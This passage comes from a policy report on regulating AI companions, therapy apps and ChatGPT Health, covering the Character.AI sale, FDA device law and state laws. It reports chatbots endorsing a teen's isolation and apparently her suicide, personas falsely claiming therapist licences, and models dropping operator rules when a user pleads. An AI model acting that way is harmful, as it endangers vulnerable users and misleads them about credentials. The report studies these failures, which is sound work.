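- checking users' ages by more than the birth date they enter;
- restricting open-ended chats for minors, and adding safeguards for users in crisis;
- letting all users delete their data before a sale.

The states argued that the company's restriction on minors was voluntary, so a purchaser could reverse it. They also said it missed young users whom the company had wrongly recorded as adults.

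In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale itself, mainly over users' chat histories. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), California's attorney general said that users, including minors, had shared personal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. Federal health privacy rules bind doctors, insurers and the firms that handle data for them, but they generally do not cover what someone tells a character on an entertainment platform, even if the conversation sounds like therapy.

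Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and business. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part of the bid at $24.7 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character Technologies said that the buyer would keep the platform running and that no accounts of under-18 users would transfer. Excluding those accounts depends on the accuracy of the company's age records, which the states dispute. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

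### What Clark's test found

Clark's study is the most direct evidence on how companions handle users in distress. He posed as a 15-year-old girl with depression, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode and a 14-year-old boy with signs of conduct disorder. As each character, he asked ten chatbots to endorse two ideas that any competent therapist would oppose, making 60 requests in total. He pressed for a clear position and counted only explicit support as endorsement.

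| Chatbot | Type | How it described itself | Ideas endorsed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General assistant | AI, not a therapist | 1 |
| Gemini | General assistant | AI, not a therapist | 1 |
| Life Coach Robin | Customised ChatGPT | AI, not a therapist | 1 |
| Abby | Therapy app | AI, like a real therapist | 1 |
| Talkie | Therapy app | AI-powered therapist | 1 |
| Earkick | Therapy app | AI, not human | 3 |
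| Shane | Character.AI persona | Licensed CBT therapist | 1 |
| Psychologist by Blazeman | Character.AI persona | Real licensed therapist | 3 |
| Replika | Companion | Virtual therapist and friend | 3 |
| Nomi | Companion | Licensed therapist, not human | 5 |

Clark gives the total as 19 endorsements, or 32%, though the figures in his tables add up to 20. In the tables, the two companions endorsed 8 of 12 ideas and the other eight chatbots endorsed 12 of 48. The companions and the Character.AI personas asked users to confirm that they were at least 18, then kept talking with users who said they were much younger.

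The chatbots did well when the danger was obvious but badly when an idea sounded like a wish for comfort. All ten opposed trying cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But nine supported the depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and speak only to her AI friends, praising it with words such as "mature" and "bold". Three, including both companions, supported her wish to join those friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising that she meant suicide.

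These results show that such failures can happen within half an hour of conversation, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. Clark chose the chatbots, wrote the cases and praised the chatbots for being supportive, which may have encouraged agreement. The study had no human therapists for comparison and included only two companions, too few to establish that such chatbots are worse in general. Because the teenagers were fictional, it also cannot show whether a real one would act on the advice, or would have done the same thing anyway. Companies have changed their models since 2025, and Character Technologies has withdrawn open-ended chat from users it knows to be minors.

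### How many users, and with what effect

Surveys show that people use chatbots for emotional support, but few separate companions from other chatbots. According to the Petrie-Flom Center essay, 39% of psychologists in a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association reported patients using AI to diagnose themselves. About a third reported patients using it to help with treatment or as an additional mental health professional. The share of patients who do this is unknown, because psychologists who reported such use might each have had one such patient or twenty. The survey also misses people who use a chatbot instead of seeing a psychologist.

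Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on technology, surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. Of these, 72% had tried an AI companion and 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. The group defined companions broadly, and a one-time survey can't show whether those 12% felt better or worse afterwards.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Most were lonely, and 3% said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Anyone who wants to restrict companions has to take those 30 or so people seriously. But the study had no comparison group, and people who had quit Replika or been harmed by it were less likely to take part.

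De Freitas and Cohen (2025) raise a different worry in *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, arguing that apps built on large language models can foster extreme attachments, similar to those between people. They name two resulting risks. One is "dysfunctional dependence", in which someone keeps returning to a companion although it is making their life worse. The other is "ambiguous loss", a term from family therapy for grief without a clear ending, as when a relative has dementia and is present but changed. A software update can cause similar grief. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in early 2023, many users complained that their companion had become a stranger. Character.AI's users faced the possible loss of their companions altogether in October 2026, when the company warned that it would shut the platform down if no suitable bid appeared.

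De Freitas and Cohen identify ways a companion chatbot could do harm, but their argument does not show how often this happens. Strong attachment is also ambiguous evidence of harm, because a lonely person may be attached to a companion that is helping them.

The lawsuits don't show how often chatbots cause harm either. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If Character.AI's 20 million monthly users had the same rate, about 1,800 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbots had no effect. Chatbots that raised or lowered the risk by a tenth would add or prevent about 180 deaths a year, and a handful of court cases is compatible with either. The real rate among these users is unknown, since many are young and some probably use the chatbots because they are already unhappy. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow similar people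 with and without companion chatbots for months, and the companies hold much of the necessary data.

### The comparison with brain stimulators

Some home users of brain stimulators treated their own depression with products sold for focus or calm, and some Character.AI users similarly confide in a product labelled "entertainment". In both cases, most customers may well have other reasons for using the product. That helps the seller, because under the 1980 cigarette ruling, users' behaviour alone makes a product a device only if people use it "nearly exclusively" for treatment. Character.AI offers many cartoon characters and is far from meeting that standard, so its users' behaviour alone would probably not make it a device.

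A company that sells a headset without making medical claims still has to consider whether the device is low risk, but the maker of a companion chatbot that avoids such claims does not. A company that sells its chatbot as entertainment does not even need the statutory exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software, because it makes no health claim for the FDA to assess.

A risk test would also be harder to write for a companion chatbot. Engineers can check a headset against a maximum charge per session, but nobody has an equivalent limit for open-ended conversation, which is where a companion's risk lies. In Clark's test, a chatbot encouraged a user to stay in a bedroom for a month, using kind sentences that would each have passed a filter for dangerous content. The encouragement was harmful because of who was asking and what the chatbot failed to say. A limit on hours would be easy to enforce,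 but it would treat a housebound user who relies on the chatbot for company the same as a teenager who is withdrawing from school.

The companies' incentives also differ. A headset maker earns most of its money when it sells the headset. Character Technologies charged $9.99 a month for its premium plan, so it gained when people kept using its companions, and that continued use may lead people to depend on them.

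Character.AI's experience gives opponents of device regulation some support. Families, a medical board, the FTC and dozens of attorneys general all acted against the company or questioned it under existing law, and it changed its product. Device review would also require a federal agency to judge conversations before the public could have them, which would bring back the free speech question that Conway left open. Novels and online forums also affect unhappy people, and no one reviews them for safety before they reach the public.

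But almost all of this action came after a boy's death, and the company could undo the most important change. The action also focused on the largest and most notorious platform. Some legislators and scholars want duties that do not depend on how a company labels its product. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Gennari and Palmieri propose a functional test that would classify a chatbot partly by how people foreseeably use it.

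## ChatGPT Health and other general assistants that disclaim medical use

The maker of a companion chatbot can say that it sells entertainment, but the maker of a general assistant, a chatbot sold for any task, hardly needs to name a purpose. People write emails and computer code with the same ChatGPT that they ask about a rash or a panic attack. In January 2026 its maker, OpenAI, became more specific when it opened a health section of ChatGPT, invited users to connect their medical records, and stated that the product was not for diagnosis or treatment.

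### What ChatGPT Health does

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced the product on 7 January. In a "Health" section of the sidebar, users could link hospital records through b.well, a company that connects American health data. They could also add Apple Health, which gathers readings from phones and wearables, and apps such as MyFitnessPal. ChatGPT then used this information in its answers. One of OpenAI's sample questions was "How's my cholesterol trending?" The company kept these conversations separate from a user's other chats and promised not to train its main models on them.

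OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians over two years. They commented on the models' answers more than 600,000 times, and their feedback shaped how urgently ChatGPT encourages someone to see a clinician.

The announcement described Health as a support for medical care that is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." However, Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* noted that OpenAI's marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms. Relieving symptoms is close to the "mitigation" of disease, an intended use included in the legal definition of a device.

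OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to ChatGPT Health, then opened it on 23 July to all logged-in adult users in the United States, including those on the free plan (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the Health section, so OpenAI stopped directing people to that section. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now use medications, lab results and recent doctor's visits in any conversation, such as when someone asks it to choose a restaurant.

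The July announcement omits the sentence about diagnosis and treatment and says instead that ChatGPT "does not replace the care and judgment of qualified medical professionals". This wording is about how far to rely on the product, whereas the January sentence was about what the product is for. The July wording could also be true of a medical device, such as a home pregnancy test, which does not replace a doctor either. A lawyer for the FDA would notice the change, but it does not prove that OpenAI has taken a new position, because the company may well keep the older wording in its terms of use.

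Other companies have similar products. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, and Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that it lets people connect medical records and wellness data to a chatbot. Amazon's Health AI service is tied more closely to a regulated healthcare provider. ChatGPT has by far the largest audience. In a January 2026 survey of American consumers, EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* found that 84% of those who used AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Google's Gemini.

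### How many people ask about their health

OpenAI reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness in January, and over 300 million in July. Those totals include many questions that would not concern regulators. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), health accounts for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide. Users ask 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance alone, and some people diagnose themselves or manage their own care when they cannot easily see a doctor. Seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours.

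The figures for mental health are less complete. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people, not far short of the number who used Woebot in its eight years. The estimate would not include most people who talk to ChatGPT about a low mood or a bad marriage.

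Data & Society told the FDA that language models function as mental health tools whatever their label, drawing on its research into everyday use of chatbots for emotional support. The researchers also found that users come to depend on chatbots in ways that look very different from the use of older digital health devices. They place chatbots that simulate a clinician or deliver structured psychotherapy in a grey zone where a wellness label no longer matches the risk. Their work is better evidence of how people use these products than of how many do. The test they suggest fits a general assistant only some of the time, because ChatGPT can simulate a therapist on request and then help the same person with a tax form.

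### The argument that ChatGPT Health is already a device

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, whose essay for the Petrie-Flom Center appeared in May 2026, argue that no new law is needed to regulate ChatGPT Health. They reason as follows:

1. Any product that meets the definition of a device is under the FDA's authority, and it is up to the manufacturer to comply.
2. One function is enough. If any part of ChatGPT Health has diagnosis as its intended use, the FDA may step in, even if other parts only encourage a healthy lifestyle.
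3. The FDA does not have to accept the company's own description, and can also consider the product's design and its known use.
4. OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask ChatGPT about health, and some will predictably use the new product to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor about a cough or a mark on the skin.
5. If OpenAI has built in nothing to stop them, that omission is an intentional feature of the design.
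6. The intended use of ChatGPT Health therefore includes diagnosis from symptoms, despite the disclaimer.

Martin and Peile also say this matters more for a chatbot than for a website such as WebMD, because a chatbot fits its answer to the user's own records, so the answer looks like medical knowledge applied to one person. They worry most about false negatives, where the chatbot reassures someone who is ill. People with little money have a strong incentive to accept that reassurance, and Martin and Peile think they are also more likely to describe their symptoms in ways that lead the chatbot to a wrong answer.

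The first three steps restate settled law and the FDA's reading of it. The fourth is now easier to support than it was in the original argument, because Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters at the launch that health was "a core use case of ChatGPT" (Fortune, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*, 2026). The argument is much weaker from the fifth step on.

### Whether knowledge and design add up to intent

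OpenAI could reply that a company does not intend every use it knows its customers make of its product. Martin and Peile do not discuss the FDA's 2021 limit on inferring intent from a firm's knowledge alone. But it would not help OpenAI much, because ChatGPT Health has no FDA authorisation and its users are mostly patients.

The FDA could therefore count OpenAI's knowledge against the company, but it is unclear how much weight a court would give it. The 1980 cigarette ruling required "nearly exclusively" medical use, and only a little over one in twenty ChatGPT messages is about health. The Health section came closer because people went there only for health, but preparing for an appointment or comparing insurance plans is not diagnosis. OpenAI merged the section into the rest of ChatGPT in July, which also made it harder to tell which product a court would consider.

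Martin and Peile rely on design as well as knowledge, but for design they point to a missing safeguard, which is weak evidence of purpose. A company that sells ladders without a warning about overhead cables may be careless, but the missing warning doesn't show that it intends customers to touch the cables. American law usually deals with such omissions through negligence and product liability, as in the families' lawsuits against Character Technologies.

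OpenAI's design choices provide better evidence. The company connected the assistant to lab results and diagnoses, and trained its models specifically for health conversations. In July it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, had improved at "recognizing when urgent care may be needed". Triage nurses also sort people by how urgently they need care, which is difficult without some idea of what might be wrong with them. The company's account makes the essay's conclusion more plausible, though it also contradicts the essay's claim that OpenAI has no legitimate commitment to its users' health.

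If training a chatbot to spot a possible heart attack counts as evidence that its maker intends diagnosis, a company that wants to avoid FDA oversight has an incentive to leave that training out. Slingshot, the maker of the wellness app Ash, has a similar reason not to run a rigorous trial on depression. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA in October to clarify that neither the use of generative AI nor the presence of safeguards should by itself determine whether software is a medical device. The Chamber represents companies that would benefit, but its request on safeguards seems right.

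Martin and Peile's proposal to restrict people from seeking medical advice in ChatGPT Health also has drawbacks. For someone with chest pain at two in the morning, a refusal could be worse than a decent answer, and the people who can least afford a doctor would lose the most. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Benton (2026) reports that Jordan Dale, who oversees medical information systems and AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, is happy for patients to use the tool if they show him the conversation. Dale worries that its answers go wrong when patients leave out context. A doctor who reads the conversation can catch this, but that doesn't help patients who have no doctor.

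### A tool that can be used for anything

Even if the FDA accepted the whole argument, it would have to decide what to review. The agency normally authorises a device for a stated use, such as treating moderate to severe depression in adults, and the maker runs trials in people with that condition. ChatGPT has no such stated use. If the FDA reviewed it for one condition, its use for all others would remain unreviewed, and a review covering every condition would take longer than any model lasts. In 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol within about five weeks of GPT-5.5.

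The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper touches on this problem but does not solve it. Covington reports that when a company builds a medical device on another company's general model, the FDA expects the company building the device to evaluate the finished device rather than the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency for device companies to cite. This would suit a start-up that builds a depression app on an OpenAI model, but it does not address ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI makes both the general model and the product that patients use.

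Marty Makary, who was FDA commissioner when ChatGPT Health was launched, showed little interest in regulating such products. In a January television interview quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, he discussed products that simply provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google", and said "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the agency would not shut something down over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. His remarks are not a legal position, and a later commissioner could take another view. Still, they probably explain why the FDA has left ChatGPT Health alone better than anything in the regulations does.

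Google is a fair comparison for a question such as "what is a normal cholesterol level?", but less so for a question about the user's own results. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA treats directiveness, meaning how strongly an output pushes someone towards an action, as a matter of degree. An answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific or more personal, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Personal answers are the selling point of ChatGPT Health. However, the FDA was discussing how risky a device is, not whether a product is a device.

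### Why software for doctors has an easier route

Medical software has another way out of the device rules, but only if it advises professionals. The same 2016 law that excluded healthy-lifestyle software also excluded some clinical decision software, which helps doctors choose diagnoses and treatments. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the criteria, and the software has to meet all four:

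- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors;
- it displays or analyses medical information, about a patient or in general;
- it supports a healthcare professional or gives one recommendations;
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI's announcement, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this exclusion. Under the new version, the agency chooses not to enforce device rules against a wider range of decision software. According to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), the FDA still oversees software that replaces clinical judgement or influences urgent care.

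ChatGPT Health cannot use the exclusion because its users are patients. The reasoning is that a doctor can check a suggestion against training and experience and reject it, but patients usually lack the knowledge to do so. Failing the criteria does not make software a device unless its maker also intends a medical use. A product aimed at patients therefore relies on the statement that it is not for diagnosis or treatment to avoid being classed as a device.

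OpenAI also sells a version called ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals and clinics. In September 2026 it released tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). In November OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* advertised improved clinical answers. The company can be open about a medical purpose when it sells to doctors, and the software may still fall outside the device rules if it meets the four criteria. Somewhat oddly, it keeps the version for patients outside those rules by denying a medical purpose, although patients are less able to spot a mistake.

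### When instructions fail

A disclaimer is meaningful only if the chatbot behaves more or less as the disclaimer says. One way to achieve this is to instruct the chatbot. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether such instructions work. The researchers told the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 that each was a decision tool in a doctor's office and did not have FDA authorisation. They also told each model that it could support a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

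The researchers then asked for advice on five imaginary patients, one each in cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. For each patient they asked about preventive care, then about an emergency, such as a severe allergic reaction or an opioid overdose. Finally they pleaded with the model: "I am just an intern and I don’t know what to do". They ran every sequence five times, which gave 25 answers per model at each stage.

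Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules, though Llama 3 sometimes began to give forbidden advice and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's broke the rules by naming a diagnosis or a treatment. After the intern's plea, the rates were 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama 3.

The preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024) rates all the suggestions as clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with its table of examples, which lists "Give aspirin" as Llama 3's advice for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither an allergic reaction nor an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding. Either the table contains an error or the rating was too lenient.

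For the overdose, GPT-4 advised calling emergency services, starting CPR and giving naloxone, the drug that reverses opioids, as any bystander should. This broke the rules in the prompt, but it was the best answer available. Following the rules perfectly would have reduced the legal risk to the model's maker but put the patient in more danger.

The study is small, and it simulated a clinic rather than testing the consumer version of ChatGPT. Both companies have since replaced the models. It is still good evidence that a sentence of instructions did not confine a general model to the uses its operator intended. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support, or one that assesses the company instead of each product, though they admit that nobody knows how to test systems this broad for safety and effectiveness.

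### Disclaimers in the chatbots' answers

Few users see a disclaimer in a product's launch announcement, so a warning inside the answer ought to matter more. Such warnings had almost vanished by early 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and symptom checkers, including 100 about mental health. Between February and April 2025, they asked every model in the study each question three times, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) to the newest models of the time. They counted a disclaimer only if the model made clear that it was not a medical professional and could not replace one.

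| Model | Year | Answers with a disclaimer | Mental health answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2022 | 26.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 16.5% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2024 | 57.2% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 2.1% | A few |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1.8% | None |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | None | None |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | None | None |

The average disclaimer rate across models fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024, and 0.97% in 2025. These averages make the decline look smoother than it was, because the 2022 figure comes from a single model and one Google model raised the 2024 average considerably. The drop among the newest models is still convincing, because four companies ended up at or near zero. The decline was steepest for mental health, where the older models had been most cautious.

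Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and reported that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their other results, since Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays. Models that read the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers. This could mean that developers removed disclaimers as their models improved, but the companies don't publish how they make such decisions.

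The study used the programming interface for software developers, so it would have missed any notice that an app such as ChatGPT shows on the screen. It also did not count advice to see a doctor. A reply such as "a lump like this needs an examination this week" would have scored zero, although it is surely more useful to a worried person than "I am an AI". OpenAI's physicians worked on advice of the first kind, so a chatbot could have become safer while its score went down.

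### What a disclaimer does

In device law, the FDA claims the right to disregard a disclaimer that a product's design contradicts, as it did with WHOOP's. But the agency then has to build a case from the product's design and known use. That would be a large undertaking for a product with 300 million weekly health users and no fixed purpose, and the disclaimer protects the company in the meantime.

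The FDA seems to give less weight to disclaimers inside a conversation. In the August paper, it took the position that an answer directing an action is just as directive when "talk to your doctor" is added. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default, called this correct. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* adds that the agency is looking at whole conversations, because an exchange that begins with general information can gradually turn into instructions. In that case, a notice at the start would not accurately describe the later answers.

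Counting disclaimers doesn't show whether they change what people do. Sharma and colleagues want one in every medical answer, adjusted to the seriousness of the question, and assume that readers would heed it. It is just as plausible that readers would ignore it, since people learn to skip warnings they see every day. The FDA treated continued medical use of WHOOP's feature as proof that its disclaimers had failed, but it had no comparison with users who saw none. The growth in ChatGPT's health questions between January and July is weak evidence for the same reason. OpenAI could test whether its warning works by showing it to a random half of users who describe worrying symptoms and asking both halves a week later whether they had seen a doctor.

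## State laws on AI therapy and companions in Illinois and California

To regulate ChatGPT as a medical device, the FDA would first have to establish what OpenAI intends it for. States do not have to do this, because their powers to license professions and enforce consumer protection law apply whether or not a chatbot is a device. In 2025 Illinois used these powers to reserve therapy for licensed people, while California imposed duties on companies whose chatbots can serve as companions, without putting any subject off limits for adults.

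### What the Illinois act forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025 and took effect immediately. Under the act, no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapy means any service "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Because the definition includes "improve", a company can fall under the ban without mentioning an illness.

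Licensed professionals have a more detailed set of rules. They may use AI for scheduling and billing, and for supporting work such as keeping therapy notes, if they take full responsibility for the results. Before AI can process a recorded or transcribed session, the patient must agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Therapists may not let AI do any of the following:

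- make therapeutic decisions independently;
- communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the therapist does not review and approve;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The act exempts religious counselling, support from peers with similar experiences, and self-help or educational material that is open to the public and does "not purport to offer therapy". Its definition of licensed professionals excludes physicians, including psychiatrists. Aldhalimi (2026) points out in *Governing AI for Mental Health* that a psychologist and a psychiatrist may see the same patient, yet only the psychologist faces the added liability for using an AI tool. Read literally, the central ban would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, though a court would probably avoid that reading.

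The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act does not give injured users a right to sue.

### Conflicting accounts of the act

Published descriptions of the Illinois act differ on what kind of law it is. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, an Associated Press report by Shastri (2025), calls it a ban on using AI to treat mental health. *AI Companions for Mental Health* (Gennari and Palmieri, 2026) describes something closer to a disclosure rule, under which apps must tell users that they are not licensed professionals and direct people in crisis towards help. Neither duty appears in the statute. Gennari and Palmieri cite only a state press release, and note in a footnote that the text no longer seemed to be on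 the legislature's website. Aldhalimi treats the act mainly as a rule for clinicians that leaves consumer tools alone, which fits its most detailed provisions but overlooks the ban that applies to companies.

"Ban" is the most accurate of these descriptions, but the ban depends on what a company offers or purports to offer. The rules for clinicians are stricter because they depend on what the AI does. Perversely, a psychologist who gave patients a chatbot for reassurance between sessions would break the law, even while supervising every conversation, but a company that sold the same chatbot directly to the same people as a self-help tool might not.

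The act also has no exception for software that the FDA has authorised, so a company gains nothing in Illinois by proving that its chatbot works. Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher on the Therabot trial, told Shastri that Illinois offered developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. Limbic's Unpacked, the telephone CBT service that the FDA chose for its Medicare pilot, seems unlawful in Illinois if licensed therapists supervise it, because an AI voice conducts the sessions.

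Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department, defended the ban by saying that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, which AI cannot truly replicate. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through the National Association of Social Workers, rejected the argument that chatbots can make up for a shortage of therapists. He told Shastri that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but that people with serious problems need more than a bot. The association's members compete with these products, which is a reason for some caution but does not refute his argument.

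### California's definition of a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Gennari and Palmieri paraphrase this as a system "intended to simulate" companionship, but the definition does not mention intent, so a company cannot avoid it just by announcing a different purpose.

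SB 243 excludes three kinds of bot:

- those whose only use is customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis, internal research or technical help;
- video game characters that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses.

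The operator of a companion chatbot must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not let the chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line. The operator must also publish the protocol on its website and warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

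Some duties apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor. The operator must tell these users that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images or suggestions.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols, and the office will publish the data. Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator broke these rules can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

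Gennari and Palmieri call SB 243 "largely procedural". It requires operators to have a protocol but sets no standard for how well the protocol has to work. They also point out that the duties to minors may discourage companies from learning their users' ages, because an operator owes the reminders only to users it knows are minors. SB 243 doesn't settle whether a company "knows" a user's age if the user has mentioned it only to the chatbot, as Clark's fictional teenagers did.

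### The same three products under both laws

Earkick, which now describes itself in terms of self-care, stayed available in Illinois, though its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that much about the law was still "very muddy". Slingshot blocked new users in Illinois from its app, Ash. In a message to them, the company urged them to email their legislators and complained that the law shut out Ash and similar apps but did nothing about the more dangerous chatbots it was meant to control.

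Earkick's approach may be legally risky. The self-help exemption covers material that does not purport to offer therapy, and the act defines therapy to include any service to "improve" mental health. An app that dropped the word "therapist" but still promised better mental health would arguably be purporting to offer therapy. "Self care" is vaguer and therefore safer. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that writes a new reply to each user counts as self-help "material" as a workbook does. Slingshot may have read the law more carefully than Earkick, or may have been less willing to take risks.

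Changing their wording would not help either company much in California. SB 243 has no exclusion for wellness, and Ash and Earkick would probably count as companion chatbots under it if they keep up a relationship with users. Slingshot's report that most Ash users felt less lonely could help a plaintiff, because it suggests that the app can meet a social need.

California's SB 243 clearly covers companion personas, even those described as entertainment. Character Technologies could not use the law's video game exclusion either, because its characters will discuss mental health. SB 243 has no rule against a chatbot claiming to hold a licence. In Illinois, the persona's description matters a great deal. The psychiatrist character that led Pennsylvania to sue would also seem to break the Illinois ban, since it offered an assessment of depression. A character described as a kind friend would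 probably fall outside the ban, even if it ran on the same model and gave the same replies.

The Illinois act probably doesn't cover general assistants. It defines therapy as a service "provided to" treat or improve mental health, and OpenAI can argue that it provides ChatGPT for every purpose. In this respect the act reintroduces something like intended use. A company that trained its product for emotional support and consulted psychologists is more exposed to liability than one that built a general chatbot, although more people may take their troubles to the general chatbot.

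California's wording is broader. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, which the law firm Crowell published before the governor signed SB 243, warned that the bill could cover a chatbot with a mainly business purpose if people could also use it for companionship. The exclusion for productivity tools applies only to a bot "used only for" such purposes, and people also use ChatGPT for other things. OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT can't meet social needs, but that would be awkward because ChatGPT remembers its users and discusses personal matters such as divorce with them.

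| | Illinois act | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care app with CBT exercises | Barred if it purports to offer therapy; otherwise the self-help exemption may apply | Probably covered |
| Companion persona | Barred if it offers therapy; probably outside if it is only a friend | Covered |
| General assistant | Probably outside | Arguably covered |
| What a company could change to avoid the rules | Its description of the product | Its knowledge of users' ages, for the duties to minors only |

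SB 243 is harder to avoid partly because it requires much less. An operator can comply by providing a notice, a hotline message and a web page, whereas a company covered by the Illinois ban has to leave the state or change its product. A ban with a definition as broad as California's would have shut out almost every capable chatbot.

### How far other states have gone

Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI in Mental Health*, screened 793 state bills from January 2022 to May 2025 and found 143 that could affect AI used for mental health. Only 28 of these mentioned mental health explicitly. Twenty of the 143 had become law, in 11 states. Across all 143 bills, six restricted AI from impersonating clinicians or simulating a licence, eight required a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts or make threats, and 33 required companies to disclose that a user is dealing with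 AI. The researchers recorded only whether a bill mentioned a topic, not how strong its provisions were.

Their search ended just before the Illinois act. Nevada passed a similar law in 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000. According to Aldhalimi, it covers psychiatrists as well as other clinicians, forbids companies from offering AI that would deliver mental health care, and bars schools from using AI as a counsellor. Utah is more permissive. It allows mental health chatbots but requires disclosure, bans the sale of identifiable health data and restricts advertising. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires crisis referrals and lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day.

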